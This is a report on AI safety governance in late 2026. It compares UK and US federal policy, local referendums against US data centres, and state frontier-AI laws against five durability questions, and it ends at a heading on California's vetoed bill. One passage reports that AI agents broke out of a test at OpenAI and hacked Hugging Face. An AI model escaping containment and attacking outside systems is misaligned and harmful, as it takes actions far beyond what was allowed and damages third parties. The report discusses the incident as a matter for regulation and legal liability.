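Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that this was not the right approach. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to Byrne only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

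Ministers came closest to a new duty in October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that they would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the rules that will accompany the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill mainly strengthens security at essential services such as hospitals, energy and water companies. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not give the institute a right to test models.

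In November, Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, check companies' safety claims, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee praised the institute but stressed that it "is not a regulator", and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Like ministers in Canada, the MPs argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. They concluded from this that Britain needs binding rules.

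On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous point. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

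Burnham had a possible focusing event. The week before, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He responded with reviews of the government's cyber defences and a cabinet committee on AI, but no AI bill. He also set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI for good. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027.

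Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before legislating at home. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. His fear is reasonable, since none of the leading American developers has its headquarters in Britain. But these companies sell their models in the European Union, which has an AI law, and a legal duty to submit to tests they already accept would be a small burden, mattering mainly if a company wanted to refuse.

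### Britain on the five questions

The table applies the test to the institute, to the bill that ministers promised and to the Online Safety Act, which covers some AI products, such as chatbots that search the web.

| Question | AI Security Institute | Promised bill on powerful models | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | No | No, ministers never introduced it | Yes, since 2023 |
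| Does an independent body have powers? | No, the institute is part of government and has no powers over companies | No | Yes, Ofcom can demand information and impose fines |
| Does that body have money and staff? | Yes, over 100 technical experts and new money in the latest Budget | No body exists | Yes, and large companies will pay fees towards the cost |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | Yes, a change of party in 2024 and of prime minister in 2026 | No, Labour dropped its own pledge | Yes, a change of party in 2024 |
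| Has anyone used it? | Yes, on more than 30 models | No | Yes, Ofcom has fined companies |

The institute has a better record than its Canadian counterpart, because Labour kept it after taking over from the Conservatives and because companies have changed their products after its tests. Burnham publicly credited Sunak with founding it. Support across parties protects it for now, but Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, pointed out in the Lords that a future government with different views could repurpose or close it overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill, one from a member who is not a minister, to make the institute an independent statutory body, but it failed to win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time. Such a law would make the institute harder to abolish, but a company could still refuse to hand over a model unless the law also gave staff the right to demand one.

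## The US federal government: orders that change with the president

Americans are about as nervous about AI as Britons. For less than fifteen months, the US government required developers of the largest AI models to report to it, which Britain has never done. President Donald Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had not replaced it.

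### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting American workers, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans were also about equally likely to make promoting innovation a priority, so the poll doesn't show which of these goals people would give up if they had to choose.

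Neither party has won much trust on the issue. Among respondents, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, a gap well within the margin of error, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. In a more recent Quinnipiac poll, cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), more than half thought AI did more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup let people answer that the harm and the good were equal, and most did, so the Gallup and Quinnipiac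 results can't be read as a trend.

Quinnipiac also found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A 2025 Gallup survey is more useful because its question included a trade-off. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

None of these polls measures how important voters consider AI relative to other issues, and AI was missing from Gallup's list of the country's most important problems earlier in 2026. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI had rarely been the main issue in the campaign. Bernie Sanders told CNN that it had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but he is campaigning to pause advanced AI, which gives him a motive to see it that way. The clearest AI-related votes were local ones on data centres.

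### A duty that lasted less than fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part bound companies. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

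Under the order, a company whose tests went badly had to report the results but could still release the model, because no one had been given the power to block it. The government would at least have known about the problem, which no British or Canadian law would have ensured.

In November 2023 the government also announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

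Trump's revocation of the order left the institute in place. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. Like Britain four months earlier, he dropped "safety" from the name but kept the testing. The centre still has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Voluntary testing thus outlasted the binding requirements that Biden's policy had placed on companies.

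### Why orders are easy to undo

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can bind private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Congress had not written the act with AI in mind and had not voted for the reporting duty, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

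A regulation would have been harder to remove. Before repealing one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports from developers, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. If the department had started earlier, the reporting requirement might have lasted another year or two, although a hostile administration could still have declined to enforce it.

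A statute would also have better protected the institute. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to give it a legal basis, but Congress passed neither. Without a statute, a commerce secretary can change the institute's name, staff or purpose with an announcement. A statute would not have guaranteed its funding, which Congress decides each year.

### The fight over state laws

With no general federal AI law in place, states passed their own, including laws on the largest developers. Republican leaders and much of the industry have repeatedly tried to override them. The House of Representatives included a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill, which it passed by one vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety, but Blackburn then abandoned it. On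 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

There was less agreement than that vote suggests, because many Republicans dropped the measure only once its defeat was certain. Their leaders soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes Republicans circulating new wording that November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

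Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some federal broadband money. The state laws stayed in force because a president can't cancel them by order, which only Congress or a court could do, but a lawsuit or the loss of funds might make a state legislature hesitate.

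The next proposals offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would also have required audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which still sought uniform national standards but focused on the largest developers. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national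 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a stronger bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and allowed the government to block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state laws. The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests.

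Many Republicans, and companies that dislike having to follow several states' rules, want a federal law largely because it would pre-empt state laws. Most Democrats would rather keep the state laws than have a weak federal law replace them. Each side can therefore prefer no federal law to the one the other offers, even if both want to prevent catastrophic risks.

### From "hoax" to "morally binding"

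The administration has not restored compulsory reporting, but it has become more interested in what new models can do. Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which cut the time allowed for government review from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

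Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA set benchmarks for which models count as frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the voluntary framework could still become the foundation for firmer oversight.

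That summer AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several developers then called for slower development of frontier models. Trump's statements over the following months were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed an order dropping the term "Artificial Intelligence" in favour of what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the era of "Super Intelligence". The same day he met AI executives and announced safety commitments from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI.

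Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, give staff the power to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. The government announced no means of enforcing these commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

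In October Trump set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the vice-president and the treasury secretary would join it. In November Trump said he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He may see these statements as consistent if by guardrails he means promises rather than regulation.

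The task force did get the companies to agree to dates. As Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies choose the auditors, and the agreement sets no deadline for the audits. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify and would go beyond what any federal rule now requires. But an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can't stop a release, and the government hasn't promised to penalize a company that ignores the finding.

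### Old consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies without a new law, because since the last century it has had the power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed issuing the subpoenas in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

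A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC has applied this standard for decades to firms that broke privacy policies they had written voluntarily. It could in principle treat safety promises the same way, so a company that advertises safeguards and doesn't apply them takes a legal risk. That might give the September commitments some force, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

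The law fits other dangers poorly. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A test agent that hacks another company may not harm consumers in that sense, and the FTC could hardly use the rule to make a developer test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking an order it has already obtained against that company.

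The FTC's independence is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Andrew Ferguson, whom he put in charge of the FTC that year, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the companies' deadlines. Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

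Private lawsuits could also lead to safeguards. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that the company broke the state's computer fraud law even though the AI acted on its own. A judgment against OpenAI would give every developer a reason to contain its agents, but it could take years, and courts can only deal with harm that somebody has already suffered.

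### Companies that ask for rules

AI companies have often asked Congress to regulate them, though not consistently. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called for regulation at a Senate hearing in 2023. By May 2025, according to Brookings, he had reversed his position. In September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of frontier models.

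In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, favors monitors inside companies and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them.

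Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are meant to control. Leading companies can afford lawyers, tests and resident inspectors, but newcomers may not be able to. The leading companies also know the most about the technology, so officials writing the rules would depend on them. The objection would be fair if a law required small developers to get approval for their models.

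The objection that regulation protects large AI companies from newcomers is weaker against a rule that applies only above a high level of capability or spending, because newcomers would not reach that level until they were large. The waiting period would delay the leading companies and give their rivals time to catch up. The industry is also not united behind the plan, since other AI investors have spent heavily on candidates who oppose regulation. But Congress has good reason to get the details of any threshold from someone other than Anthropic.

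### Money in the midterms

Most of the election money came through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest such group in AI, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed the industry's effort. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described this effort as a campaign to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

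The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's count for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million was spent on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The $21.3 million includes money spent both for and against him, so it doesn't show how far the industry's attacks caused his defeat. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

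Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network still had $34 million in the bank. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went on contested general election races. Leading the Future also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke donor disclosure rules.

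*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of both chambers, and many Republicans who had never taken a position on AI also lost. The results show that the industry's money could not save most of its candidates in a bad year for their party, but they don't show that voters punished anyone for taking it.

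### Three bills and very little time

Congress had passed no AI safety bill by early December 2026, but like Britain it had legislated on a narrower harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Almost no one in Congress opposed it.

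By mid-September, Semafor's Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on frontier models before the midterms. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed the lack of consensus and Trump's opposition for the inaction. The proposals that followed were stronger than earlier ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

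- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against others, as in the Hugging Face hack. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.
- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent organisations.
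- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the earlier version, has not formally joined it.

Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If officials decide informally which models companies may release, they are using a power Congress never gave them, under standards nobody has published. A company that objected would have no clear way to appeal, while one with friends in the White House might be able to settle the matter privately. A statute would constrain the government as well as the developers.

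The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy said that developers should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The bill would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most other duties would start 18 months after it became law.

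In early December the SAFE AI Act was still only a discussion draft. Any bill this Congress has not passed will expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, much as AIDA did when Canada's Parliament was prorogued. The sponsors can bring all three proposals to the new Congress, but a Democratic majority would not be enough to pass them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A strong federal law before 2029 therefore depends on support from a good number of Republicans, or on the president changing his mind again.

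### The federal government on the five questions

The table leaves out the three bills, which would all fail the first question, and the June 2026 order, which creates no duty for developers.

| Question | Biden's reporting duty | CAISI | September 2026 commitments | FTC consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | No, a presidential order | No | No | Yes, a law dating from 1914 |
| Does an independent body have powers? | Yes, the Commerce Department could demand reports, but could not stop a model | No powers over companies | No, companies hire their own auditors | Yes, it can demand documents and testimony and bring cases, though Trump has dismissed commissioners |
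| Does that body have money and staff? | Yes, existing Commerce staff | Yes, but Congress sets its funding each year | No regulator exists | Yes, but they cover most of the economy |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | No, Trump revoked it | Yes, with a new name and purpose | Not tested | Yes, many times |
| Has anyone used it? | Yes, briefly | Yes, for voluntary tests | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Yes, subpoenas in 2026 but no published outcome |

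The FTC does best because Congress gave it broad powers more than a century ago, long before the public feared AI. But it has only a general mandate to protect consumers, so whether it pursues AI companies depends on who runs it. The next chair could close an investigation without any change in the law.

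## Local opposition to data centres in the United States

American towns could act against data centres without waiting for Congress. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters opposed data centres in 40 of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo.

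Other counts differ slightly. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) used a consulting firm's figure of 45 measures. The election website Ballotpedia counted 47 in the year up to 13 November, 46 of them limiting data centres (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, sorts 50 measures planned for 2026 into 24 bans or temporary pauses, 10 advisory questions, nine votes on particular projects, and seven rules on approval or zoning. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes Mother Jones as writing that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centres or halted all planned ones. That claim overstates the result, because at least five of the November votes, all in Illinois, were only advisory.

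### How anger became law

Local opponents had two advantages over people seeking federal AI laws. American cities and counties already control land use, so nobody had to create a regulator. In many places, a small group of residents can also force a vote. In a September count cited by Montminy, 31 of 38 measures had come from citizens' petitions.

Trenton, Ohio, shows how few people it can take to force a vote on banning large data centres. In July 2026 residents petitioned to amend the city's charter to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. The developer Prologis planned to use ten times that much at a site on former farmland there. The council refused to put the ban to voters, saying that the petition had 336 signatures and needed about 820, a tenth of all registered voters. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that 128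 were enough, a tenth of the number who had voted in the last city election, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

Trenton's voters then approved the ban by 80 to 20 per cent (Knobel 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). The ban has no end date and blocks a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre, but its effect on the Prologis site, where construction had already begun, is unclear (Nissley 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*).

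In April, the council in Sunbury, another Ohio city, barred new data centres until 31 January 2027, while Amazon was planning a $2 billion one there, according to WOSU's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Residents then petitioned for a permanent 25-megawatt limit. The council had to put it on the ballot whether or not it agreed with the proposal, according to 1808Delaware (2026), a local news site.

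Sunbury voters passed the limit, which takes effect when the county certifies the results. The city must enforce it, but the city manager said the city's lawyers were still working out what it meant for Amazon, according to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). A resident who backed the measure argued that it should stop Amazon's project because the city had not yet approved a development agreement.

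Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure that requires the city to hold a referendum before approving any plan worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors factory. About 63 per cent voted for it, as Schulz (2026) reported in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. The measure does not ban data centres, and it would apply equally to a new car factory. A Milwaukee business group warned that the uncertainty could send investment elsewhere. The site already needs $30 million of environmental clean-up.

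Harwood's voters rejected a proposal milder than most of those that passed elsewhere, with 325 of 430 voting against it. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. They may have voted differently because the town already had a data centre on the way. The developer Applied Digital had broken ground on it more than a year earlier, and promised jobs and other economic benefits.

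### Pauses and cancelled projects

Local moratoria are harder to count than ballot measures, because a council can pass one at an ordinary meeting. The Marietta Times (2026) reported that dozens of Ohio municipalities had passed moratoria by August 2026. Most moratoria last months rather than years. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a 180-day pause for data centres of 2,500 square feet or more.

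Some states have considered going further. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it while agreeing that a moratorium would be appropriate, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2026). New York launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites that moratorium as an example of governments restricting data centres before any developer has proposed one.

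Data Center Watch, run by the research firm 10a Labs, counts data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter figure at 45 projects worth $68 billion. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders cannot easily check how it decides that opposition caused a delay.

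Another firm, Relae, counts only projects cancelled after community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion in planned investment, some of which developers might never have spent.

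### Why people object

Opponents mostly talk about how data centres affect the surrounding area. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) listed electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised utility costs and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years. Trenton's campaigners worried about noise and water, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026).

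Secrecy made many opponents angrier. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. The resident who led Harwood's campaign said people there learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, 87 per cent of voters opposed data centres in an advisory vote after learning that local leaders had held early talks with a developer. Holding a hearing before officials commit might therefore remove some of the opposition without changing the building.

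It is harder to tell how much general dislike of AI adds to local opposition. In a national poll quoted by Miller, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the figure combines the two. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reported that 59 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Fortune (2025) reported that 44 per cent said in September 2025 that they would welcome one nearby. Neither figure separates objections to AI from objections to the building.

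Joliet, Illinois, voted on data centres to power AI, and nearly 80 per cent of voters said no. Four Illinois townships near St Louis voted on data centres in general, and between 74 and 83 per cent said no. Mentioning AI made no obvious difference, but the comparison is rough because these are different places and most voters probably knew the buildings were for AI.

The timing also suggests that AI itself is not the main cause. American nervousness about AI has barely changed since 2023, while cancellations more than doubled in a year. The opponents are also not mainly people who refuse to use AI. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of American adults had tried a major AI tool. If the same was true of Trenton's voters, at least half of them had both tried one and voted for the ban. Distrust of AI may still matter slightly, since people who expect little good from it have less reason to put up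 with the noise.

### What the votes change

The groups of measures in Montminy's tracker all govern buildings, sites and the way officials approve them, and none concerns the safety of AI models. A company could run a dangerous model in a 20-megawatt data centre, or in a 250-megawatt one in the next county, without violating Trenton's charter.

Opponents have had more success with the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. South Dakota passed two laws in 2026 that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to cut tax breaks for data centres, and eight states passed such bills, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies government budgets. Only Maine repealed all its data centre tax breaks.

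In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996, after data centres' effect on electricity bills became a campaign issue (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats also did well elsewhere that night, so the issue may not fully explain the result. The commission can act without any new law.

The bans have stopped some projects. Officials in Ohio said that new limits in the cities of Oregon, Defiance and Upper Sandusky had already led a developer to abandon a significant project, according to WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026). But Relae and Data Center Watch count only the sites that developers lose, so their counts don't show how much those developers build elsewhere instead.

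Data centre construction has kept growing nationally. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that new projects were starting at a rising rate despite delays and moratoria. Investment was also rising despite the second-quarter losses, according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). As much as half of the capacity planned for 2026 could arrive late, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). That figure does not measure the effect of local opposition alone, because data centres also wait for grid connections and equipment.

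A six-month pause in one town probably delays a national company very little, because it can build elsewhere. Statewide pauses could matter much more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a statewide pause, and Georgia is among the main centres of new data centre construction.

### Bargaining power or wasted effort?

Some people who care about AI policy see local refusals as useful pressure. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that most people have no influence over AI companies, so they use "whatever leverage they can get". Trenton residents can vote on a building that the industry needs, but not on how OpenAI tests its models. If enough places refuse, companies may accept wider rules in return for permission to build. Bernie Sanders has explicitly proposed such an exchange by calling for a national moratorium until strong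 regulations are in place.

The weakness of this argument is that companies may be able to win towns over without changing their models. OpenAI and others have begun to promise perks and community benefits, according to Rogelberg, and a town that objects to its electricity bills may reasonably accept lower ones. The essay concedes that moratoria probably push construction to other countries. It also warns of worse to come, after someone who left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre.

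Critics can also say that campaigns over sites use up effort that could go into laws on AI itself. In Ohio, campaigners tried to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts into the constitution. They needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July 2026 and fell short. They now hope for a vote in November 2027. Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout this November has made that harder, because the number of signatures they need depends on how many people voted for governor. Even if the ban passes, it will not regulate AI models.

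The criticism that opposing data centres diverts effort from campaigns for model testing assumes that the same people would otherwise have joined those campaigns, which is doubtful. Many became involved because a developer planned to build next to their homes. It is also unproven that their opposition gives campaigners bargaining power to win AI safeguards. New York has both a pause on hyperscale data centres and a law on the largest AI developers, but the law came first, so the pause can't have produced it.

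### Local rules on the five questions

These measures are binding, unlike Britain's testing agreements. But they protect only against harms from the buildings, such as noise and higher bills.

| Question | Ohio charter bans | Temporary moratoria | Janesville's referendum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | Yes, in city charters that only voters can amend | Usually a council resolution or ordinance | Yes, in a local measure that voters passed |
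| Does an independent body have powers? | Cities can refuse projects, but have no powers over AI models | The same, until the pause ends | Voters can reject a project |
| Does that body have money and staff? | Ordinary city staff | Ordinary city staff | The city runs the referendum |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | Not tested, though Trenton's petition survived a council refusal | Not tested; most end within months | Not tested |
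| Has anyone used it? | Yes, officials credit three with ending one project | Yes, to hold off new projects | No |

The charter bans are the most likely to last because a new council cannot repeal them. Their main weakness is that the state legislature could override them all at once, since Ohio's constitution lets cities make such rules only where they do not conflict with general state law. Developers have a reason to ask for such an override, and Trump, who said communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", would probably support it.

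## California, New York and Illinois: laws on the largest AI developers

Laws in California, New York and Illinois come closer to regulating how companies test their models than the local votes on data centres, which don't affect testing. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California passed its law only after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stronger one.

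### The bill that Newsom vetoed

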